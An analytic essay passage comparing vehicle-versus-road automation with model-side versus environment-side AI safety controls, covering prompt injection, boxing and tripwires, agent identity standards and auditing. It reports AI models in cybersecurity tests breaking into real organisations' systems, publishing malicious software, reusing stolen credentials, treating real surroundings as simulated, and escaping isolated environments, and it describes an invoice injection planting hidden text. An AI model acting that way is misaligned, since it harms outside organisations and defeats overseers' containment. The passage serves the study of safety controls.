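The forecasts also got the timing wrong. GAO counted 35 recommendations due by the end of 1997, of which the FAA and its partners had fully carried out one, though they had made substantial progress on many others. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most busy airspace to broadcast their positions, but a requirement to receive the broadcasts is still pending. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that members of Congress agreed on such a rule in November 2026, after a 2025 midair collision in Washington. Senator Jerry Moran thought the debate could still run into 2027, according to *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says* (Daleo, 2026). The receiving equipment would show pilots nearby traffic, but controllers would still be responsible for keeping aircraft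 apart.

Free flight is a useful test of the idea that sponsors shape forecasts. Highway agencies expected the intelligence to be in the road, and airlines expected it to be in the aircraft, so each favored the part of the system it controlled. Two examples are weak evidence, and RCA and GM are counterexamples, since they favored the road in the 1950s but owned no highways. Still, it is easy to check who paid for a forecast, and probably worthwhile.

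### Trains, ports and warehouses

Railroads have relied heavily on the track to detect trains and set signals since the 1870s. In a track circuit, an electric current runs through the rails of one section. When a train enters the section, its wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, which turns the signal behind the train red. Like RCA's buried loops, the circuit detects vehicles regardless of what equipment they carry.

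Trains stop so slowly that somebody else has to confirm the track ahead is clear. At 36 meters per second, about 80 miles per hour, a train that brakes at half a meter per second squared needs 36² / (2 × 0.5), or about 1,300 meters, to stop. A car braking at 8 meters per second squared from the same speed needs 81 meters. Even a perfect camera on the train can't see 1,300 meters around a bend.

Newer systems divide the job between a control center and the train. In 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, Congress required positive train control on major American rail lines. A control center radios each train its speed limits and permission to proceed, and a computer on the locomotive brakes if the engineer doesn't obey. Railroads own most of the track and the locomotives, but they still needed a law and twelve years to get the system running on all the required lines. They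 finished at the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline.

Rail planners also expected work to move from the track to the train sooner than it has. In the 1990s, European planners designed a signaling level at which trains would report their own positions and railroads could remove the detectors from the track, but few main lines have removed them.

The guided road of the 1950s succeeded in ports and warehouses. A container terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless vehicles in 1993. Vehicles of this type steer by markers in the pavement, and a central computer assigns their trips. The terminal owns the vehicles and the ground, and it can keep everyone else out.

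Amazon's warehouses are a closer comparison, because the owner stayed the same while workers' access to the robots' areas changed. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose small robots moved shelves in areas closed to workers and navigated by reading printed codes on the floor. In 2022, when Amazon wanted robots to work outside closed areas, it introduced Proteus, which was meant to move among employees and had on-board sensors to detect them. This is only one company, and sensors had also become much cheaper by then.

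### The end-to-end argument

Designers of computer networks face a similar choice. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark of MIT considered which functions belong inside a network and which belong in the computers at its ends. They argued that if doing a job completely and correctly requires knowledge held by the programs at the ends, the network can't do it alone, though a partial version in the network may still improve performance.

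The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file. One computer reads the file from its disk and sends it over the network to another computer, which writes it to a second disk. A disk, a memory chip or the network can damage the data along the way. To detect damage reliably, the second computer reads the finished copy back, calculates a checksum (a short number that changes if the data change) and compares it with the original's. The computers would need this check even if the network were perfect, because the disks and memory chips could still damage the data.

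In an example from MIT, a machine that passed data between networks swapped two bytes inside its memory about once for every million bytes. The network checked the data on each link, but these checks missed the swaps because they happened between links. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the programmers had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

The network's contribution can still be worth having. If each packet of data has a chance p of getting lost, a file of n packets arrives complete with probability

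(1 − p)^n

If p = 0.001, the chance that all 1,000 packets arrive is 37 percent. For 10,000 packets it is less than 1 in 20,000, and the ends would spend most of their time starting over. A network that replaces most lost packets on the way saves much of that work, but the final check is still needed.

The argument fits obstacle detection quite well. Barriers and roadside monitors can remove most hazards from a lane, but a muffler can fall off a car inside the barriers, so cars still need a sensor and brakes. Once the sensor is good enough for ordinary streets, equipment in the road only improves performance.

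In other ways, roads are very different from networks. A computer can get a new copy of a damaged file, but a car can't undo a collision, so partial protection in the surroundings is worth more on a road. The computers at the ends of a network also have what they need to check the file, while a car may be unable to detect a child behind a parked bus, even if a camera on a pole can.

Capacity and separation are harder still, because they involve many vehicles at once. Keeping two aircraft apart requires knowledge of both, which controllers already had. This weakens the apparent case for free flight, that each pilot knows most about their own aircraft. Saltzer, Reed and Clark offered their argument as a guide to design and warned that identifying the ends takes care. In traffic, the end could reasonably be the individual car or the whole stream of cars, and where the equipment goes depends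 on which one is chosen.

### Conditions that favor each location

The cases differ in who owns the surroundings, whether the owner can keep others out, whether anyone can require equipment, and whether one side gains by acting alone.

| Case | Who owns the surroundings | Restricted access | Required equipment | Gain from acting alone | Where most of the work happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on public roads | Governments, which own few of the cars | No, except on special lanes | Slowly, through new cars | Yes, for the car buyer | In the vehicle |
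| Keeping airliners apart | Governments run the control system | Yes | Yes, with long notice | Yes, for the ground, which can direct any aircraft it can track | On the ground |
| Keeping trains apart | Often the railroad | Yes | Yes | Little for a single train | On the ground, with braking on board |
| Port vehicles | The terminal operator | Yes | Yes | One owner gets the whole gain | In the ground and a central computer |
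| Early warehouse robots | The warehouse operator | Yes | Yes | One owner gets the whole gain | In the floor and a central computer |

An owner who controls both the ground and the vehicles can equip them together and keep the savings. Restricted access removes surprises that on-board sensors would otherwise have to handle. If someone can require every vehicle to carry certain equipment, a system can rely on it being there. Where none of these conditions holds, the function tends to be provided by whoever can add it alone and profit from it, which on public roads is the carmaker or the fleet operator.

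Five cases are weak evidence for this explanation, though it sounds sensible. Restricted access and required equipment go together in every row, so we can't tell from the table which of them matters. It may be that neither is decisive, since trains and airliners also need far more distance than cars to avoid a collision, and that alone might explain why they depend on systems on the ground.

A neat pattern could also arise by chance. If each of the five outcomes were a coin flip, a single yes-or-no condition would match all five once in 32 tries. Someone who considers four different conditions, and lets each favor either location, has eight chances to find a match, so at least one would fit perfectly a quarter of the time. The real chance of a false match is higher, because anyone who picks the cases and the conditions already knows how the cases turned out.

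Open-pit mines are a useful check on the reasoning above because one company owns the site and the trucks, keeps the public out and can equip everything. By that reasoning, mines should have put markers in the road. Instead, since about 2008, some have run driverless trucks that carry their own satellite receivers and obstacle sensors and take assignments from a central computer. Haul roads move as the digging advances, so a buried marker would soon be in the wrong place.

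## Where AI safety controls sit today, and where people expect them to sit

AI developers and their customers can put safety controls in an AI agent or in its environment, much as engineers could put the intelligence for automated driving in the car or in the road. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions, such as sending messages, running software or spending money. An agent-side control is a safety property that a developer trains or builds into the model. An environment-side control is a measure outside the model that limits, checks, records or stops what it does. Most commercial agents in 2026 run with both, so people mainly disagree about which to rely on more.

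### Paying an invoice

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,800. The agent reads the emailed invoice, finds the matching order and tells the bank to transfer the money. But a criminal has broken into the supplier's email and changed the account number on the invoice. The criminal has also hidden a line of white text there, telling any agent that the new account is already verified. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection.

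Controls in four places could stop the payment. The "deployer" in the table is the company that puts the agent to work.

| Where | Control | How it could stop the payment | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | Trained judgment and refusal | The model compares the account number with earlier invoices, ignores the hidden text and asks the manager | The hidden text misleads the model |
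| On the developer's servers | Filters and account monitoring | A separate program scans the invoice and flags the hidden text | The filter misses unfamiliar wording |
| In the deployer's software | Permissions, a sandbox and a log | The software lets the agent pay only accounts on an approved list | Somebody has also let the agent edit the list |
| In the wider world | Identity checks, payment rules and liability | The bank finds that the account holder's name doesn't match the supplier's | The criminal opened the account under a similar name |

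A sandbox is a computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. It wouldn't stop this payment, because the agent has to reach the bank, but it could keep a misled agent out of the payroll records. A log wouldn't stop the payment either, but it would help the company find which document caused the mistake. Liability works even more indirectly, because if the law makes banks cover such losses, they have a reason to check names more carefully.

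The approved list works no matter how convincing the hidden text is. But it can't distinguish a criminal's account from a real supplier's new one, so a person has to check every change. A model with good judgment could sort out many of these cases, for example by suggesting a call to the supplier's usual number, but nobody can guarantee that it will judge any given case correctly.

### Capability control and motivation selection

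The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people. Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it tries to do. Bostrom listed four methods of each:

| Capability control | Motivation selection |
|---|---|
| Boxing: confine the system and its channels to the outside | Direct specification: give it explicit rules or goals |
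| Incentives: arrange its surroundings so that cooperating pays | Domesticity: give it modest goals with little effect on the world |
| Stunting: limit its abilities or its information | Indirect normativity: give it a procedure for working out what to value |
| Tripwires: test it automatically and shut it down at signs of trouble | Augmentation: start with a system that has acceptable motives and make it more capable |

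In the invoice example, the approved list is a mild form of boxing, and an alarm that freezes the agent after three odd payments is a tripwire. Training the agent to do only its assigned task resembles domesticity.

Most everyday cases, including the bank's name check and the agent's trained caution, can be classified the same way using Bostrom's distinction or the one between agent and environment. The two distinctions differ when a developer leaves dangerous chemistry out of the training data, which limits the model's capability but does so inside the model.

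Bostrom thought of capability control as a temporary or supporting measure. A system that can affect nothing is useless, and any channel through which it helps people might also let it do harm. A far more capable system might find weaknesses that its designers overlooked. So he expected that people would eventually have to give AI systems the right motives, while warning that this was very hard to do and to verify.

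In the years after the book appeared, researchers learned to train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which gave developers a practical but unreliable form of motivation selection. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 mostly produced text, and developers relied heavily on trained refusals and filters. When agents began to browse, run code and buy things, every deployer had to decide what the agents could access.

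### Infrastructure for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest proposal for putting controls outside agents. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with and affect their surroundings. This infrastructure has three functions, each of which could help with the invoice.

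**Attribution** connects an agent to information about who is behind it. In identity binding, somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or to a particular action. The bank could then check that the agent acts for the company whose money it is spending. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when a court asks. A certificate could add a verified claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use.

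**Interaction** covers the rules and channels for an agent's dealings with others. An oversight layer could let the manager cancel the transfer before it goes through. Giving agents and human customers separate channels could let a bank slow down one channel without slowing the other.

**Response** deals with harm after it has begun. The company could report the false invoice to a shared system, and the bank could reverse the payment.

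Chan and colleagues use the term "system-level" for interventions on the agent itself, such as training and prompting, and say these complement infrastructure. They count an agent's memory and basic supporting software as part of the agent, so "system-level" covers slightly more than the model. Their main argument is that improving one agent doesn't determine how agents from many makers will deal with each other and with strangers. Infrastructure can also reward good agents. For example, a certification system could warn agents not to trade with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as a browser warns people about websites without a secure connection.

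The proposal's main weakness is adoption. An agent ID is useful only if the bank recognizes it, the same problem that stalled V2X radios. Oversight layers and reversible payments, by contrast, help the first company that installs them. Chan and colleagues note this difference but don't rank the proposals. They also acknowledge that people can strip identity information from a file, and that some online services know a user only by a pseudonym.

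Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider what happens when large numbers of agents trade with each other. They call the result a sandbox economy and classify such economies by origin and permeability. People may design a sandbox economy, or it may emerge without a plan. Its permeability is how easily money and shocks pass between it and the human economy.

Suppose purchasing agents bargain in credits, which their owners can exchange for dollars. If exchange is unlimited, a bidding error could empty a company's bank account before anyone notices. If the company limits exchange to $10,000 a day, it can't lose more than that in a day, but its agents can't usefully buy more than that either. A fully impermeable economy, in which credits can't be exchanged for dollars at all, would be safe to experiment with, but its agents couldn't pay real invoices.

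Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned, permeable economy unless people act to prevent it. Making the boundary less permeable is a collective action problem. A company that walls off its own agents loses business immediately and does little to protect the wider economy if its competitors don't do the same.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make the bluntest case for environment-side controls in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that most questions about an AI model's safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use it. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment.

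A phishing email may look like an ordinary one about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary business email too.

Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a criminal, and a model refuses 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 90 from criminals, fulfills the other ten, and refuses 4,995 from honest users. About 98 percent of the requests it refuses are therefore honest.

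Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse should mainly be where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which also work against phishing emails written by people. They don't call training useless, and they make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for memorized copyrighted text. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection.

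Cullen O'Keefe replied that spring in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024), arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements against either don't help. This is probably closer to the truth than the original claim, and the original essay already concedes part of it in its exceptions.

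The argument from missing context is strong for deliberate misuse, but considerably weaker when an honest user wants the agent to avoid a mistake. A criminal who controls what the model can see will hide the purpose of a phishing email. The office manager wants the agent to detect fraud and can give it years of invoices to compare. An agent that opens attachments and visits web pages itself can also get more context than the chatbots of early 2024 could.

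Some dangers also stay with a model from one use to the next. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream safety" for the traditional engineering practice of assessing a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather in which a self-driving car will operate. Researchers who work on the most capable AI models also study "upstream safety", which includes whether a model could evade human control in any setting. If a model tends to take reckless shortcuts, every deployer inherits that tendency, though the damage depends on what each deployer lets the model do.

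### Why developers train values into models

Developers increasingly write down the values and behavior they are trying to train. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that companies around the world have begun to publish such documents, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. One reason is that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn something broader from it. If developers train a model to recommend professional help whenever somebody mentions feelings, even when that doesn't serve the person, the model may learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs.

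The constitution relies on Claude's good judgment, but it also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, in case training has produced mistaken values that nobody has noticed. It says Claude doesn't have to act as the last line of defense against misuse, because Anthropic and deployers have their own safeguards.

OpenAI makes a similar case for judgment in its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The office manager, for example, probably never thought to write an instruction about trusting white text in an invoice.

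OpenAI's update organizes its Model Spec around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open about what it does, help people choose and act for themselves, and work carefully. The first value is the foundation. When instructions conflict, a chain of command determines whose apply, with OpenAI's own boundaries at the top. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully behave this way.

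Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's values as rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Mowshowitz also quotes a new rule, at the highest level of the Spec, that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz sensibly objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects.

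Another argument for training is economic. A developer trains a model once, and every customer gets the result, including a small company with no security staff and badly chosen permissions. But a flaw in training reaches every customer too. Developers also have an interest in this approach, since a trustworthy model is what they sell.

### Models that reached real systems

The rule about simulations addresses a problem that came up that summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations during tests. A longer analysis, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed in September and added a fourth incident.

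Each test, built by an outside partner, gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's public models have, as is normal in such tests.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points partway through the record, with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real.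 It acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it recognized the error, but in most reruns it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

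In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which puts the fault in the test environment. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they read evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both descriptions are reasonable, since either isolation or the models' own behavior could have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have stopped all the incidents, but also that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

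The risk from the two layers together is

chance of harm = chance that the environment fails × chance that the model then acts harmfully

In a later test that imitated the conditions of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Suppose, using invented error rates, that one test environment in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake. Mythos 5 would then produce about 8 harmful runs in every 10,000, and a newer model about 3. Keeping Mythos 5 but reducing the mistakes to one in 10,000 would lower the number to about 0.8, and making both changes would lower it to about 0.3. Anthropic is unsure how well the test predicts behavior in the real world.

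The last term in the formula covers how the model behaves after the environment has failed, which ordinary tests may never measure. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

Isolation can't help when the task requires a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. An invoice agent also needs a connection, because it has to reach the bank. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

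The four incidents are a small and unusual sample. All of them involved instructions to hack something, which most agents never get. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also trained the models it was analyzing, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### When anyone can download the model

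An open-weight release lets anyone download and run a model's weights, the numerical values learned in training. The developer then has no server between the user and the model, so it can't filter requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model after finding a problem. The second row of the invoice table therefore doesn't apply to open-weight models.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring a notable potential advantage of closed models. A developer can look at hundreds of requests from one account and learn much more about its owner's purpose than it could from a single request. It can't do this when people run the model on their own computers.

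A small business that runs an open model unchanged gets whatever caution the developer trained into it. An honest deployer can also add permissions and logs. But a determined user can retrain the model to remove its refusals, often with little money or data. Because criminals can easily remove an open model's agent-side controls, defenses against criminals depend mainly on banks, email providers, other potential targets and the law.

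How much this matters depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that risk low when open models are used to find software flaws, and substantial when they are used to make nonconsensual intimate images. Their method is still useful, but their judgment about hacking predates all the models in the 2026 incidents, and somebody should redo it for models of that strength.

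### Permissions, identities and auditors

Software companies already know how to limit what a program may do. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, a server issues a digital pass that lists the holder's rights. For the invoice, the pass might let one agent, acting for one manager, pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 until six o'clock. The payment system checks the pass and refuses anything else, regardless of what led the model to request it.

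The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working out how such standards apply to agents. The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that the institute began a broader program on agent standards on February 17. That month it was also collecting comments on a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They propose a project on how to:

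- distinguish agents from human users
- grant agents rights and enforce them
- link an agent to the person who delegated a task
- record what the agent did
- track where its data and instructions came from

Many of the draft's hardest questions are still open. Security engineers try to give each program only the access it needs, a rule called least privilege, but Booth and colleagues ask how to do this when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. An agent looking for a missing order may need to search email, shared files and an old accounting system. It would fail if its permissions were too narrow, but broad permissions would give it more to misuse if it were misled.

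The project would begin with agents inside businesses, where one organization has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. For now, it leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. Starting inside businesses is sensible, but it may exclude the supplier's agent, and Chan and colleagues' case for infrastructure is strongest for interactions between parties that don't know each other.

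*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the draft. In late October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on the subject.

The standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA also published guidance on incidents that month. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers cases in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or security measures. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The document's ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting agents down, and checking containment before restarting them. None of the ten headings is about training better values, though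 a document on incident response would naturally focus on what operators can do.

The White House has obtained promises that cover both kinds of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September. In early December, the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

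| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

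An external auditor could examine the inside of a model, the restrictions around it, or both. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should monitor the "alignment of models" and ensure that models don't access systems in unexpected ways. Alignment here depends on the model's training, while access also depends on permissions and isolation.

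So far these are promises to set up checks. The accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published deadlines also set no consequence for a company that releases a model despite a problem an auditor found.

### Forecasts of where controls will sit

Explicit forecasts of where AI safety controls will sit are scarce, and there seems to be no expert survey on the subject like Underwood's on cars. In 2023, the group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would match people at various tasks and how likely very bad outcomes were, but not how the work of preventing harm would be divided between models and their surroundings.

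What exists is mostly a set of arguments that imply a forecast:

| Source | Expectation about location | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Limits on capability are a stopgap, and good motives must eventually do the work | People keep far more capable systems safe for decades mainly by confining them |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | Defenses against misuse will almost always be outside models | Trained refusals stop most misuse, and outside defenses add little |
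| Chan and colleagues, 2025 | Infrastructure outside agents will be indispensable | Agents from many makers trade widely and safely without shared IDs or certificates |
| Tomašev and colleagues, 2025 | By default, agents will trade in an economy with few barriers to the human one | Strong barriers appear without any coordinated effort |

None of these expectations has a date, and most mix prediction with advice. Narayanan and Kapoor write that defenses against misuse must sit mainly outside models, which could be good advice even if companies ignore it. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents are statements of intent. Both companies are trying to train better judgment, but neither document predicts that trained judgment will replace permissions or payment checks.

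Even a forecast with a date attached would be hard to score, because controls overlap. Suppose criminals send 1,000 false invoices. The model catches 90 percent of those it reads, and the bank's check independently catches 80 percent of those it receives. If the model works first, it stops 900, the bank stops 80 and 20 get through. If the bank screens the accounts first, it stops 800, the model stops 180 and 20 again get through. Counting stopped payments would credit the model with 92 percent of them when it works first and 18 percent when the bank does.

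A fairer measure of each control is how much worse things would get without it. Removing the model's judgment would let 200 false invoices through, and removing the bank's check would let 100 through, regardless of which control came first. These figures assume that the two controls' errors are independent. If one forged document fools both, each control is worth less as a backup than the figures suggest.

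Forecasters could avoid some of this trouble by predicting a specific requirement. One forecast might be that by the end of 2029 most large American banks will refuse payments from an AI agent unless it presents a credential naming a legally responsible person or company. Anyone could check that by reading the banks' terms.

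## What the driving case can and cannot say about AI safety controls

Self-driving cars are the most familiar example of AI acting in public, so AI forecasters often cite them. Most published lessons from these cars concern how long things take. Anyone forecasting where safety controls will sit also has to check whether the causes of the highway planners' error apply to AI.

### What writers have learned from self-driving cars

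In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He made similar bets about a dozen times and lost. In *Self driving car bets* (2023) he writes that he had put the chance at 60 percent, but would have said 30 to 40 percent had he been older and more careful. Waymo was in five American cities at the end of 2025 and passed ten during 2026, roughly three years after his date.

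Christiano's main lesson is that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than it looks from outside. But he says that concluding reliability will delay every use of AI would be "overindexing on a single example." Driving demands constant vigilance, while a software engineer can test a program before anyone relies on it.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the delay to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 as a "march of nines." Reliability of 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had gained two or three in his five years there. At two years per nine, getting from 90 percent to 99.999 percent would take eight years, even if the first demonstration looked nearly finished.

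Karpathy also thinks that because remote staff support driverless cars, companies haven't really removed the person but have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He suggested looking for the equivalent of these hidden workers in other uses of AI.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use cars to argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. A game-playing program can improve by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious expansion on real roads. They also argue that safety was good for business, since Waymo did well while its less careful competitors, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, failed. It helped that regulators could suspend a permit and that people could easily tell whose car had caused a crash. With social media, by contrast,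 researchers still disagree about what harm the products do. The pattern is plausible, but it is based on only four companies, and Waymo had an unusually patient owner.

A former adviser to the US highway safety agency is more pessimistic in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), counting at least 25 confirmed American deaths linked to AI in cars since 2016 and blaming both companies and officials for not understanding the technology.

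Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026), in *Relational Archetypes*, compare automated vehicles and AI agents directly. They treat autonomy as a range along which responsibility and control gradually pass from a system's operators to its developers. They focus mainly on how agents and people cooperate, compete and clash, and they call their framework preliminary.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closest to forecasting where AI safety controls will be located. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he expects that through 2035 large language models will be "surrounded by lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in." He writes that boxing the models in improves them, which more training doesn't necessarily do.

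Brooks (2023) also thinks the car industry put too much of the work in the car. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, he points out that earlier changes in transport came with new infrastructure, from Roman roads to airports, and argues that changes outside the vehicle could have brought self-driving cars much sooner. China's connected roads are some evidence against this, because the companies that could use them built taxis that don't rely on them. But China built most of those roads after the on-board technology already worked, so we can't tell from them what equipped roads would have done in 2010.

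None of these writers uses the highway planners' mistake to predict which AI controls will sit inside the model and which outside. That inference is separate from their work and should not be attributed to them.

### Car, fleet operator and road

| In driving | For an AI agent | Typical controls for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | The AI model | Trained judgment and refusals |
| The fleet operator, with its maps, service area and remote staff | The deployer, and the developer if it runs the model on its own servers | Permissions, filters, logs and human approval |
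| The road, traffic law and police | Banks, websites, standards bodies, insurers and courts | Identity checks, payment rules and liability |

The planners of the 1990s mostly debated the top and bottom rows, but much of the outside help that driverless taxis now use comes from the fleet operator. A forecaster who asks only whether AI models or public institutions will provide safety could likewise overlook the deployer.

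Any lesson from the driving case is limited because highway planners were deciding where to put the work of driving, while a safety control only has to prevent harm. A company can hand an entire task to an AI model and still keep every check on that task outside the model.

The work of automated driving moved into the vehicle, but much of the control over it stayed outside. License plates still identify cars, courts still assign blame for crashes, and in November 2026 California could still order Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways.

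### Are the same causes present for AI?

Platoon lanes stalled because highway agencies and drivers each had to invest before the other's investment was worth anything. Most AI controls don't have this problem, since a company can set a spending limit on its own agent today. Shared agent IDs do have it, but a few large organizations could start such a system. If ten banks held 80 percent of business accounts, ten decisions would cover all of those accounts, whereas V2X needed radios in millions of cars.

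AI safety controls clearly involve a mismatch between who pays and who benefits. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year and make a serious mistake in one of every 10,000. Each mistake costs the company $50,000 and outsiders $200,000, so the year's ten mistakes cost the company $500,000 and outsiders $2 million. A control that prevents all ten for $800,000 would save society $1.7 million overall but leave the company $300,000 worse off. Deployers will therefore tend to pay for controls that protect themselves but provide too few that protect outsiders. If the law made the company pay even a fifth of the outsiders' losses, its own cost from the mistakes would rise to $900,000 and it would buy the control.

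Falling costs favored the car over the road, and AI models are improving much faster than car sensors did. In its June 2026 technical report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result to date on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection. The report also describes a plan to move a control into the model. Anthropic had dealt with some child-safety problems mainly by changing the written instructions its chat service gives the model, and it planned to address them in training for later models.

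But cheap intelligence also improves the checks around an agent, because a second model can read its actions and flag suspicious ones. Researchers disagree about which use matters more. *Think Before You Act* (2026) argues that governance should be part of the agent's own reasoning. Before each consequential action, the agent would consult a set of rules, then proceed, correct itself or ask a person. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) instead calls for narrow permissions, checks on risky actions, audit trails and a way to undo what an agent has done. The two proposals are compatible, and the first would still need somebody outside the agent to write the rules.

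Highway equipment covered only a small part of the road system, and drivers wanted cars that helped them everywhere. Similarly, when an AI agent works on the open internet, the office manager's company can control its own payment software but not the supplier's email or website, so the agent needs its own judgment there. This favors putting safety controls in the model, as long as the agent's owner wants it to behave well. Drivers hardly ever want to crash, but a criminal with an open-weight model wants to cause harm, so broad protection against that user has to come from the likely targets.

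Sponsorship probably shapes forecasts about AI too. Developers write at length about trained judgment, while companies that sell outside controls advertise them on San Francisco buses, as Brooks noticed. Brooks is an exception, because his company builds warehouse robots that do all their computing on board, yet he favors equipped roads and boxed-in language models.

### Differences between cars and AI agents

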